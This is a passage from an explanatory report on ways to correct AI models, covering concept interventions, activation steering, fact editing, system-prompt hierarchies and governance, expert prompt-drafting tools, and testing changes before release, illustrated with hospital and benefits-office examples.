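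Corrections can also spoil right answers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adjusted concepts across two large sets of test images. On everyday photographs, the adjustments corrected 41% of the wrong answers and changed 2.7% of the right ones, raising accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. On photographs of birds, they corrected 61% of the wrong answers but changed 9.9% of the right ones, so the model lost about one right answer for every two it gained.

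### How people use concept controls

Real users correct far fewer concepts than these simulations assume. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) recorded whether participants changed any concept in each case. They were much less likely to do so when the model had the concepts right (odds ratio 0.19). But even when the model had a concept wrong, the fitted odds imply that a typical participant intervened in only about 12% of cases. Excluding participants who never used the controls raises this to about 35%.

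People also use the controls to explore. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that about half of the experts' interventions corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features. Interventions became less frequent over time, which the paper attributes mainly to participants' growing understanding of the model, though it does not rule out that some lost interest. A hospital that logs changes to concepts should therefore ask users to mark corrections, so that analysts don't mistake exploratory changes for evidence of a fault.

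The evidence from doctors is encouraging but thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which seven participants used interactive concept explanations to read prostate scans. The study reported better understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. Two ten-participant studies of the same task found little benefit from attribution methods, but the three studies differed in design.

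### Sparse autoencoders and activation steering

Most networks have no concept layer, and concepts are hard to recover from them after training. When Koh and colleagues searched an ordinary network for the ten knee concepts, their estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' readings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model. Knowing where a network represents a concept is also not enough to know how to change that concept without changing others.

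As in the example of asthma and wheezing, one unit often responds to several things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that developers train to split the first network's activations into simpler components, only a few of which are active for any one input. It writes the activations as a sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations for one input. Each v is a component's direction, a fixed pattern across those activations, and each a is the strength of that pattern in this input. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the components don't capture.

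Suppose a network has two units, and a photograph of a banana with a handwritten label gives them the values (4, 7). The autoencoder has a "text" component with direction (1, 2) and a "banana" component with direction (1, 0), and b is zero. It gives text a strength of 3 and banana a strength of 1, so the two components add up to (4, 6) and leave a remainder of (0, 1). The first unit responds to both text and bananas, so switching it off would affect both. Subtracting the text component, (3, 6), leaves (1, 1) and keeps the banana component intact.

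Activation steering means changing such components while the network runs. To choose one, the user needs to know how much each component contributes to the answer. A common estimate is

R = a × dy/da

where y is the score of the answer and dy/da is the amount by which y changes for a small change in a. If the text component has a strength of 3 and each extra unit adds 2 points to the score for the wrong answer, its attribution R is 6. The user can then move a slider, m, which changes the strength to

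a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting the slider m to −1 removes the component, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its strength from 3 to 6. The attribution is reliable only for small changes, so the program has to rerun the network to measure the actual effect of removing the component. The slider also cannot add a concept that the network missed, because doubling zero still gives zero. In a concept bottleneck model, however, a radiologist can mark a spur that the network did not detect.

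### The SemanticLens study

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) put these controls into SemanticLens, a web-based tool, and observed eight machine learning researchers and engineers using it. Seven had never used activation steering. In sessions of about 40 minutes, they thought aloud while looking for faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

Both faults were known weaknesses of CLIP, and the researchers prepared images to trigger them. In the first task, writing in a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Each task had two images, shown with their correct labels. Participants began with only the components' attributions, descriptions and example images. They got the sliders once they began to suspect a cause or stopped making progress.

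| | Writing in the picture | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt by trying different sliders, without recognising the fault or finding the component responsible. Two others recognised the fault and corrected it without identifying the component. The second task took fewer attempts, perhaps because participants had learned from the first or because it was easier.

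Seven participants suppressed components they suspected, while only two amplified components they wanted. One participant did both, turning down text components until the score for "zebra" fell from 72% to 11%, then turning up banana components until "banana" reached 80%. Labarta and colleagues suggest that their interface may have encouraged suppression, because it ranks components by their contribution to the wrong answer.

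Only one participant understood that the slider multiplied a component's strength. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought they were fine-tuning the model, or training it further. This misunderstanding is serious for anyone who has to account for a change, because new weights would affect every later image, while the slider affected only the current run.

The sliders seemed to improve the participants' reasoning. Before they had the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five also acknowledged, without prompting, that their conclusions about cause and effect had limits. But because everyone worked without the sliders first, some of this improvement may have come from practice.

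### Why a corrected answer does not justify a change

The perfect success rate is limited evidence of how well the method would work on harder faults, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Participants knew the right answer and could keep moving sliders until the model produced it. Turning up the banana components makes the answer "banana" more likely, whether or not the error occurred because those components were too weak.

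Suppressing a component is a better test because it shows whether the wrong answer depended on that component, though only for one image. SemanticLens did not provide a score for the wider effects of each change. One participant wanted such a score to help decide "is fixing this behavior locally worth the global effects?"

The researchers also describe a model that classifies skin lesions. It missed a melanoma after someone had put the word "regular" on the image, and suppressing a component that responds to text restored the correct answer. A hospital might want to suppress this component for every patient, but if the component also responds to fine dark lines in the skin, the hospital would miss some melanomas that it now detects. The one corrected image cannot show whether the component responds only to writing. To justify the change, the hospital would have to test it on many other images,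 including ones without writing.

There is little reason to expect doctors or caseworkers to do as well, because the participants were machine learning practitioners and the cues were easy to see in the images. A doctor also usually has no correct label to aim for. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) argues that a model is interpretable only relative to a particular user. Under its definition, the user must be able to translate the model's inputs into familiar terms, reason from them, and reach the same result as the model. Doctors may well be better than engineers at judging whether a medical concept fits an image. But since seven of eight practitioners misunderstood the slider or could not explain it correctly, doctors would probably need a much clearer one.

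### Stronger steering and poorer text

Developers can steer a language model in a similar way, often without a sparse autoencoder. They run the model on texts that have a quality they want, such as joy, and on texts that lack it. The difference between the average activations gives a steering vector, v, which the program adds to the activations as the model writes:

x′ = x + λv

The number λ sets the strength. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, used this method to give an 8-billion-parameter model six different emotions at eight strengths. They then asked 190 people to rate the texts. The participants did not steer anything themselves. The results for disgust, on scales from 0 to 7, show the trade-off:

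| Steering strength (λ) | Perceived disgust | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 |

Diallo and colleagues recommend steering strengths of around 0.15, above which the text became less clear. But disgust was still faint at that strength. The best setting also depends on the emotion, and steering towards surprise hardly worked at any strength. Some emotions also brought others with them. For example, texts steered towards anger also struck readers as more disgusted and sadder.

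One of the researchers' examples suggests that steering a model's style can also change its content, although they compare style to a filter that changes the phrasing and leaves the facts alone. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about a hearty dinner and board games. Steered towards anger at a strength of 0.20, it described a family that couldn't afford a washing machine and a father who spent the evening drinking beer. Texts at this setting were nearly as easy to understand as unsteered ones, with an average rating of 5.58 against 5.91. A hospital that steered its assistant towards a warmer tone would therefore have to check the medical content as well as the readability.

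Steering can also damage abilities that seem unrelated to the target. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses which components to steer, and how strongly, based on a plain-language request. The study steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as concise or empathetic, while they answered 171 exam questions.

| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer |
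|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8-billion-parameter model | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| Accuracy, 70-billion-parameter model | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Strength of the requested style, smaller model (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Coherence, smaller model (out of 5) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

The worst result came when Auto Steer made the smaller model "educational and accessible". Accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. Some of the lost marks were for answers that the model never stated properly, and a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less. But a user who asks for a friendlier tone has no reason to expect any loss of knowledge.

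### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is a prompt, a written request to the model, and the broadest comparison so far favours prompts. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They measured how clearly each method expressed a target concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other behaviour. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting method without also causing more side effects overall.

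Some methods do beat prompting on narrower tests. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt strongly affects the model's activations at some words and barely affects them at others, whereas popular steering methods do not follow this pattern. They trained a steering method to imitate prompts, and it compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues tested a version of this method on the smaller model, it raised the expression of the concept by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.96 for the prompt. But it also lowered the relevance of the answers to the question by 0.48 points, against 0.11 for the prompt. A method can therefore express the concept more strongly than prompting does and still score worse overall on a test that counts more of the side effects.

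*Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that more accurate descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's components closed most of the gap between steering and prompting in how clearly the model expressed a concept. Earlier steering results may therefore have been weak partly because researchers steered the wrong component.

Steering works best with broad targets. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting for the least specific targets but fell further behind as targets became more specific, while prompting worked about equally well at every level of specificity. A hospital's corrections tend to be specific, such as "Do not advise that asthmatics with pneumonia can go home" rather than "be cautious".

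An intervention's side effects can be worse in languages other than the one it was developed in. Yang and colleagues developed their interventions in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the target concept mostly remained, but 11 of the 13 methods they compared, including prompting, reduced the relevance of answers more than they did in English. A hospital that checks a change only in English could miss harm to its Spanish-speaking patients.

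These experiments used fairly small open models, so they do not settle how steering would affect the strongest current models. Most users of commercial models cannot test this because they have no access to the activations. Where users do have access, one practical advantage of steering is that they can adjust its strength in small steps. For most changes in behaviour, though, a hospital should try a written instruction first.

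### Language models built with named concepts

Developers can also build the concepts into a language model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their software collected descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.

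Just before Steerling-8B produces a word, its activations pass through a concept layer. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum of three parts: contributions from named concepts, contributions from unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and a remainder. If a named concept has a strength of 0.8 and each unit adds 1.5 points to the score for "home", the concept contributes 1.2 points.

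This structure reduces performance somewhat. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which other developers had trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Across a range of smaller models, the performance loss did not grow with size, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately.

A user can amplify or suppress a named concept without retraining the model. However, subtracting a concept to suppress it also raises the score of any word whose score the concept lowers. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. For example, if each unit of this concept adds 0.8 points to "journal" and takes 0.3 from "breakpoints", subtracting two units lowers "journal" by 1.6 but raises "breakpoints" by 0.6. Steerling-8B therefore applies the subtraction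 only to words whose scores the concept raises, so the score for "breakpoints" doesn't change.

This gives more direct control than searching a finished model for components, but it has gaps. Software assigned the concept labels, so a hospital would need to check that each label matches its concept's effect. Part of each answer also comes from unnamed concepts, which may still carry some of a named concept's influence after it is suppressed. More importantly, most faults a doctor reports are not concepts. If the model wrongly advises that asthmatics with pneumonia can go home, suppressing "asthma" will make it write less about asthma, but the doctor needs it to keep discussing asthma and correct its advice.

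### Editing a stored fact

Fact editing tries to change a connection of this kind directly in the model's weights. In a well-known method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, the researcher first uses causal tracing, which Labarta and colleagues list among the ways to find the components behind a particular computation. The researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another, observes which ones change the answer, and then rewrites the weights at the location this identifies.

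The rewriting treats a layer of the network as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the pattern of activations that stands for the subject, and the weights, W, turn it into a value, Wk, that leads to the answer. To make the same key produce a new value, v, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited fact always comes out as intended at this layer. For any other key, q, the output moves by

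(v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The last fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. If it is 0, the value stored for q does not change. If the key for bronchitis has an overlap of 0.6 with the key for asthma, an edit meant only for asthma also moves the stored value for bronchitis by 60% of the full correction. Meng's method adjusts the formula to disturb other stored facts less, but it cannot remove every overlap.

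An edit can also apply too narrowly. If a nurse asks "Which pneumonia patients can go home?" without mentioning asthma, the model may use a different key and give the old advice. The doctor who requested the edit would have to try many phrasings and related conditions to find out how far it extends.

At present, fact editing requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that rents its assistant from a provider can only ask for an edit. A hospital that runs an open model could make the edit itself, but the change would affect every user and conversation, and nobody could list the affected answers in advance. Fact editing therefore belongs in the same tier as retraining. If the bad advice came from an outdated guideline in the document library, replacing the guideline is simpler and much easier to reverse.

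## Changing a language model through written instructions

A hospital that wants its assistant to handle asthma differently can start by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions. This requires no access to the model's weights or activations, and the hospital can quickly delete the sentence. But the sentence only changes how likely the model is to give particular answers, including answers to questions its author never thought about.

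### Who instructs the model

System-level instructions are standing texts, such as a system prompt, that software places ahead of the user's message in every conversation. The model processes everything as one long text. Providers train their models to give some parts of this text priority over others. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe the usual order of authority:

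1. The provider sets baseline rules that nobody else may override, such as bans on certain content.
2. The application developer or deployer adds instructions for a particular use, within the provider's limits.
3. The end user can save lasting preferences, such as a request for short answers, but these rank lowest.

If a developer has told a model to avoid content about real public figures, the model should refuse a student's request for an essay on Taylor Swift.

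This arrangement can make an answer hard to trace. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant whether a pneumonia patient can go home, and the answer leaves out the hospital's standard warning about asthma. Four instructions might be responsible:

| Author | Instruction | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Do not make treatment decisions for individual patients | The provider |
| Company that built the assistant | Keep answers under 80 words | The company |
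| Hospital | Warn about asthma when discussing whether a pneumonia patient can go home | The company and the hospital |
| Nurse | Skip the standard warnings | The nurse and the hospital |

The hospital's rule outranks the nurse's preference, so the model should have given the warning. It may have left the warning out to follow the nurse's preference, to stay under 80 words, or because it classed the warning as a treatment decision. The nurse can read one of the four instructions, and the hospital can read two. Most providers keep their own instructions confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to make attacks harder. Asking the model for its reasons would not establish the cause, because its explanation may be plausible but wrong.

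The hospital can still experiment with the parts it controls, for example by deleting the nurse's preference and asking the question ten more times. If the warning reliably comes back, the preference was at least part of the cause. If not, the cause may be an instruction the hospital can't read, a retrieved document or the model's training, and the hospital will need help from the company that built the assistant.

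### What 287 papers claim

Neumann and colleagues reviewed what researchers say system-level instructions can achieve. They searched for papers from 2022 to 2025, found 923 records and kept 287. They sorted the papers' claims by goal and by whether instructions were said to help or hinder that goal. Six of the eight categories concern the system's behaviour, and the other two concern the instructions themselves.

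| Goal | Claims in favour | Claims against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's values | Stating values explicitly makes unsafe answers rarer | Models follow built-in values more reliably than values that users define |
| Accessibility to non-specialists | Developers can change behaviour at once by editing text | People can read the text but cannot predict its effect |
| Adaptability to a field or role | Instructions can express an organisation's own policies | Models lose track of rules in long or contradictory texts |
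| Performance | Well-designed instructions raise accuracy | Some studies find no effect, and long instructions add cost and delay |
| Stability | A clear order of priority keeps behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow the lower-ranking instruction more reliably |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many attacks | Attackers can extract instructions, or use them to cause harm |
| Implementation (writing and maintaining them) | Repeated trial and revision produces good instructions | Automatically improved texts can drift from their intended meaning |
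| Auditability | Documentation lets reviewers link decisions to instructions | Frequent edits make it hard to establish which version was active |

Researchers do not even agree on length. Some report that longer, more specific instructions work best, and others that shorter ones do.

Some of these contradictions may not be real, since the papers tested different models on different tasks. The review also catalogues claims and doesn't measure effects, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how often an instruction will fail. But it does give the hospital good reason not to rely on a published success with a different model and task.

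The review's central point is that readable text does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which an organisation satisfies a disclosure rule with a carefully worded prompt while the system behaves differently. An auditor who reads "treat all claimants equally" in a benefits assistant's instructions learns what their author wanted, but has to compare the assistant's answers to different claimants to find out whether it does so.

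### The case for starting with instructions

Written instructions are still the most accessible way for most organisations to control a language model. A caseworker who cannot retrain a model or edit its activations can write an instruction, and colleagues, lawyers and claimants can read it and object to it. A deployer can try a new instruction within minutes and withdraw it just as quickly. Yang and colleagues also found that instructions performed well compared with activation steering.

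Organisations already depend on written rules that people follow imperfectly. A hospital keeps its hygiene policy even though some staff forget to wash their hands, and it checks whether they comply. It can likewise keep an assistant's written instructions and check whether the assistant follows them.

The ease of editing instructions creates its own dangers. In 2025, an unauthorised edit to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok sent many of its answers off topic. Neumann and colleagues also worry that organisations will use instructions for problems that need another remedy, because instructions are easy to write. If an assistant relies on an outdated guideline, for example, telling it to "use current medical knowledge" is a poor substitute for replacing the guideline.

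Many of the failures in the review involved models that developers have since replaced, and better models may follow instructions more reliably. Neumann and colleagues argue that better models alone cannot solve the problem, and they are probably right about hidden instructions. Even if a model followed instructions perfectly, a hospital could not predict the effect of its own rule without knowing the rules that take priority over it.

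### Rules on system prompts in the United States

Few governments have written rules specifically about system prompts. Neumann and colleagues found eight relevant documents and examined the American and European approaches closely.

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires US agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately put partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or other documents.

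The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supplied the details in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires agencies to request basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. Agencies that decide they need more information may also request system prompts. OMB recognises that developers, vendors and agencies may each add instructions, but the memo's list of model evaluations does not mention system prompts. Neumann and colleagues interpret this as an assumption that reading a prompt is enough. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) also criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

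The order remains in force. The OMB memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory under a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026, which includes contract templates.

A new contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers. It allows the government to test a model's output for bias and truthfulness. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases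 bias, weakens safeguards or makes output less truthful. This comes closer to governing the model's behaviour, although the government is not obliged to run the tests.

### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign up to this chapter must describe their model's intended behaviour to the EU's AI Office, including the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. Model evaluators should also receive this description, so the Code connects the description to testing more directly than the OMB memo does.

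The Code does not specify which system prompt it means. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, notes that xAI's Grok 4 had different prompts for its chat service and for developers who built on the model. Only the chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions. Chan argues that providers should submit the prompts for all their own systems, but thinks the Code probably doesn't cover prompts written by other companies that build on the model. On this reading, the Code doesn't cover a hospital's or benefits office's own instructions. Neumann and colleagues add that the Code doesn't require providers to log prompt changes or run a new evaluation after them.

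The Code is still voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the law behind it since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but did not delay these powers.

An organisation that writes its own instructions therefore gets little help from either set of rules. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency offers a more useful example. In a trial that uses language models to assess suppliers' applications, it planned to keep prompts under the same change controls as models and datasets.

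### Drafting instructions with experts

People who write instructions for a model need to see how those instructions affect its behaviour. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) first observed nine clinical mental health experts in 19 workshops, run with OpenAI from January to April 2024. The experts wrote rules for answering people in distress but had no model that followed their drafts. One warned that a seemingly good rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

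The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared editor connected to a language model. A session runs as follows:

1. The experts read a few scenarios, which are realistic conversations between a user and a chatbot.
2. They agree on criteria for a good policy, for example that it should draw on professional practice.
3. They draft rules together in the shared document. They can put tentative rules in a separate block that the model does not receive.
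4. Each expert tries the draft privately. The program gives it to the model as a system prompt, and the expert regenerates the last reply in a scenario or continues the conversation.
5. If a reply looks wrong, an expert can show it to the group, who rewrite it together. The program then suggests a rule that would lead to the rewritten reply.
6. The group saves a version. The program reruns every scenario, and the experts compare the replies with those from earlier versions before they revise the rules again.

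Suppose a group of lawyers notices that the model advises a tenant without asking where the tenant lives. They add a rule requiring the model to ask for the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. When they save the draft, they also see how the rule affects the model's answers in the other scenarios, including any in which the user has already named a state.

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, who worked in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler program, which had the same shared editor and model but no built-in scenarios, criteria or suggested rules. The researchers counted a rule as new if it was missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies and from an earlier set of principles by legal experts. Of the 77 rules drafted with PolicyPad, 40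 were new (51.9%), compared with 10 of the 55 drafted with the simpler program (18.2%).

The new rules were often practical. One group wanted the model to answer questions about what a person can do, but to refer the person to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Several groups wanted it to collect key facts before giving advice.

However, when experts rated policies from another group in their field, they agreed with the more novel policies and the others about equally, and found the considerations in each about equally important. Participants accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested, so some of the new ideas may have come from the software. The two people who judged novelty agreed only moderately at first, and five participants had taken part in the earlier workshops where experts helped design the tool. Each drafting task began with only five scenarios, and the study did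 not measure whether the finished policies worked on conversations the experts had not seen. The study is decent evidence that experts write more original rules when they have good tools for trying them out, but it doesn't show that those rules make a model safer.

### Settling disagreements over shared instructions

Participants rarely challenged each other during the sessions, but the groups differed on important questions. Lawyers disagreed about whether a model should suggest actions to the user, and mental health experts disagreed about whether it should act like a therapist. This problem is harder for a public office, because the people affected by its instructions usually do not take part in writing them.

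Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, proposes that communities and public bodies maintain such prompts together, much as programmers maintain open-source software. Each prompt in the "Prompt Commons" would have a version number and a record of who wrote it, for which place, and what value it is meant to promote. The commons can operate under three sets of rules:

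- Open: any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content.
- Curated: a maintainer reviews each prompt, and every release must represent a minimum range of groups and places.
- Veto-enabled: the curated rules apply, and designated organisations can also block a prompt they consider harmful until a review with a deadline reaches a decision.

Suppose a benefits office proposes the instruction "Send all claimants to the online form", and a disability organisation files a veto because some of its members cannot use the form. The office cannot release the prompt until the reviewers decide, and the reviewers would have to log the outcome. They might add an offer of telephone help.

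The commons can keep several competing prompts for questions without an agreed answer. A further prompt instructs the model to list what these prompts have in common, name the conflicts, and propose a compromise or rank the alternatives. The wording of this further prompt could favour one side, so Mushkani would also give it a version number and open it to challenge.

The evidence comes from a small pilot in a large North American city. Participants recruited through local organisations wrote 443 prompts about streets and public spaces, and software expanded the collection to 3,317, mainly by paraphrasing. A language model then judged 50 short cases. In each, it could favour cars, favour walking, transit and accessibility, or choose a compromise. It chose a compromise in 24% of cases with one author's prompt and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the commons. This shows that the choice of prompt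 matters, but the open collection produced much the same shift as the others, so the result is no evidence that reviews or vetoes made a difference.

Twelve raters from six social groups also scored how acceptable the answers were for their group, on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.35 for the single author's prompt, 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 for the collection with vetoes. However, the groups' averages differed more with vetoes than with curation alone, and each group had only two raters.

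In a simulated log of incidents, the time to fix a harmful answer fell from 30.5 hours under open rules to 5.6 hours with vetoes. These figures depend on the workflow that Mushkani assumed. Mushkani presents the whole pilot as an illustration, not as proof of a general effect.

There are also objections to the idea itself. Well-funded organisations might dominate the commons, and published instructions can help attackers. Mushkani's answers include setting minimum representation for different groups, and publishing the change log while restricting access to the instructions themselves. Compromise is also a poor goal for many public services. A claimant who asks whether she qualifies for a payment needs the correct answer, regardless of what stakeholders would agree to. For a benefits office, the simplest part of the proposal is probably the most useful, namely a version history that links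 each answer to the instructions behind it.

### One new sentence at a benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office has an assistant that answers claimants' questions online. Caseworkers notice that it often tells people they qualify for housing support when they haven't said how many people live with them. The office adds one sentence to its instructions: "Before answering a question about eligibility, ask for the claimant's age, income and household size." The new instruction is much like the rules the PolicyPad groups wrote. Staff try it on three questions that lack these details, see that it works, and release it.

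A week later, a woman writes that her landlord has evicted her and asks whether she is eligible for an emergency payment tonight. The old version would have given her the emergency line's number, but the new one asks for her age, income and household size, and she gives up.

The sentence did exactly what it was supposed to do, but the office had tested it only on the cases it was meant to help. Before changing anything, the office should have done the following:

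1. Save the current instructions, the model's version, the documents it retrieves, and any of the vendor's instructions that the vendor will share.
2. Collect past questions, remove personal details, and sort them into groups. The collection should include questions that the sentence is not meant to affect, and more emergencies than a random sample would contain.
3. Run the old version on every question, and then run it again. The differences between the two runs show how much the answers vary when nobody has changed anything.
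4. Write down which answers should change and which must not get worse. Here, the office might refuse to accept any decline in emergency cases.

It should then have run the new version on the same questions and asked caseworkers to grade the answers without knowing which version had produced them. With invented results for 200 questions, the comparison might look like this:

| Type of question | Questions | Acceptable before | Acceptable after |
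|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility, with facts missing | 60 | 24 | 54 |
| Eligibility, with all facts given | 60 | 54 | 51 |
| General, such as the income limit for a couple | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Emergency | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 151 | 164 |

The overall share of acceptable answers rises from 75.5% to 82%, but the share in emergencies falls from 90% to 50%. This drop would be even harder to see in a random sample of ordinary questions. If 40% of them lacked facts, 40% were complete, 18% were general and 2% were emergencies, the overall share would rise from about 70% to 87%.

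The small declines in the second and third rows may be due to chance, and a statistical test can help to judge whether they are. But caseworkers should also read every answer that went from acceptable to unacceptable. They might find that the assistant now asks people for facts they have already given, or asks about income when someone only requested a phone number.

The office could add an exception: "If the claimant has no food, no money or nowhere to stay, give the emergency number first." It then has to rerun all 200 questions, because the exception may affect the other groups. Someone who writes "I have no money left for a holiday" might now get the emergency number. The office should also try new questions, since it has adjusted the instructions to suit the old ones. The new tests should include long conversations in which the emergency comes up late, and questions in the other languages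 that claimants use.

This sentence affects how quickly people in need get help, so it belongs with changes to thresholds in the three tiers described earlier, even though it looks like a change of wording. The manager responsible for emergency payments should have a say in approving it.

The office should keep the 200 questions and rerun them every month, even if it hasn't changed its own instructions, because the provider or the vendor may have changed theirs. Without this test, the office might not learn of such a change until another claimant gives up.

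## Testing and justifying a change before release

The benefits office now has a table showing which answers improved and which got worse, but someone still has to justify the new sentence. A justification is the stated reason for a change and evidence that the change does what its author intended without unacceptable side effects. A reviewer can check it before release, and a reader two years later can judge whether the reason still holds.

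### What a justification contains

A reviewer needs six things:

- The fault, stated so that someone else can test it.
- The intended effect, including which outputs should change and by roughly how much.
- The evidence that the change has this effect.
- The cost to others, such as worse results, extra work or fewer free beds.
- The alternatives the author rejected, with reasons.
- The condition for reversal, meaning a result that would make the hospital undo the change.

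Whoever makes a change should decide before release what would make them reverse it, because people who have argued hard for a change can usually find a reason to keep it.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how to justify repairing the asthma fault. Version 4 of the pneumonia model scores every patient as if the record listed no asthma.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Version 3 gives asthmatics a lower risk of death than otherwise identical patients. Last year this put 31 of 200 asthmatics below the 10% threshold for admission. |
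| Intended effect | About 30 more asthmatics a year score above 10%. No other patient's score changes. |
| Evidence | We rescored 980 patients from the year before last, whom nobody had used to design the edit. Of 190 asthmatics, 29 moved above 10%. The other 790 patients kept the same scores. |
| Cost to others | About 30 extra admissions a year, or 150 bed-days at five days each. Of the 29 patients, 28 survived, so version 4 agrees less well with the old records. We accept this because nearly all of them had intensive care. |
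| Alternatives rejected | A 5% threshold would admit 120 more patients a year and still miss an asthmatic who scores 3%. Retraining without the asthma variable could shift the effect to wheezing. If we only sent asthmatics to a specialist, other programs would still use the wrong score. |
| Condition for reversal | Return to version 3 if the weekly comparison finds a changed score for anyone without asthma. Review the edit if it adds more than 15 admissions in three months. If we go back, every asthmatic sees a specialist. |

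The entry on cost reports that version 4 makes 28 new errors and corrects one, if a reviewer treats admitting a patient who survived as an error. This seems to count against the edit. The hospital has a good answer, but it must give it openly, because a reviewer who discovered the 28 survivors later would have reason to doubt the rest of the document.

### Counting what a change breaks

Analysts should test a new version on cases that nobody used to design it. They usually divide past cases into three sets. They train the model on the first, compare candidate versions on the second as often as they like, and use the third only once, for the final test. If they revise the change after a poor final result, they need new cases for the next final test. Cases from later months are especially useful because they also show whether the patient population has changed.

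Overall accuracy on those cases can hide a lot of damage. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how far an update fits what users have already learned about a system. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

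Suppose a hospital compares an old model and a retrained one on 1,000 patients. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 920, but the new one gets 40 wrong that the old one got right. It keeps 860 of the old model's 900 correct answers, so its compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%. It also corrects 60 of the old model's 100 errors.

These two accuracy figures are consistent with a compatibility score anywhere from 91.1% to 100%. The new version gets 80 cases wrong, and the old version may have got all of them right, or none.

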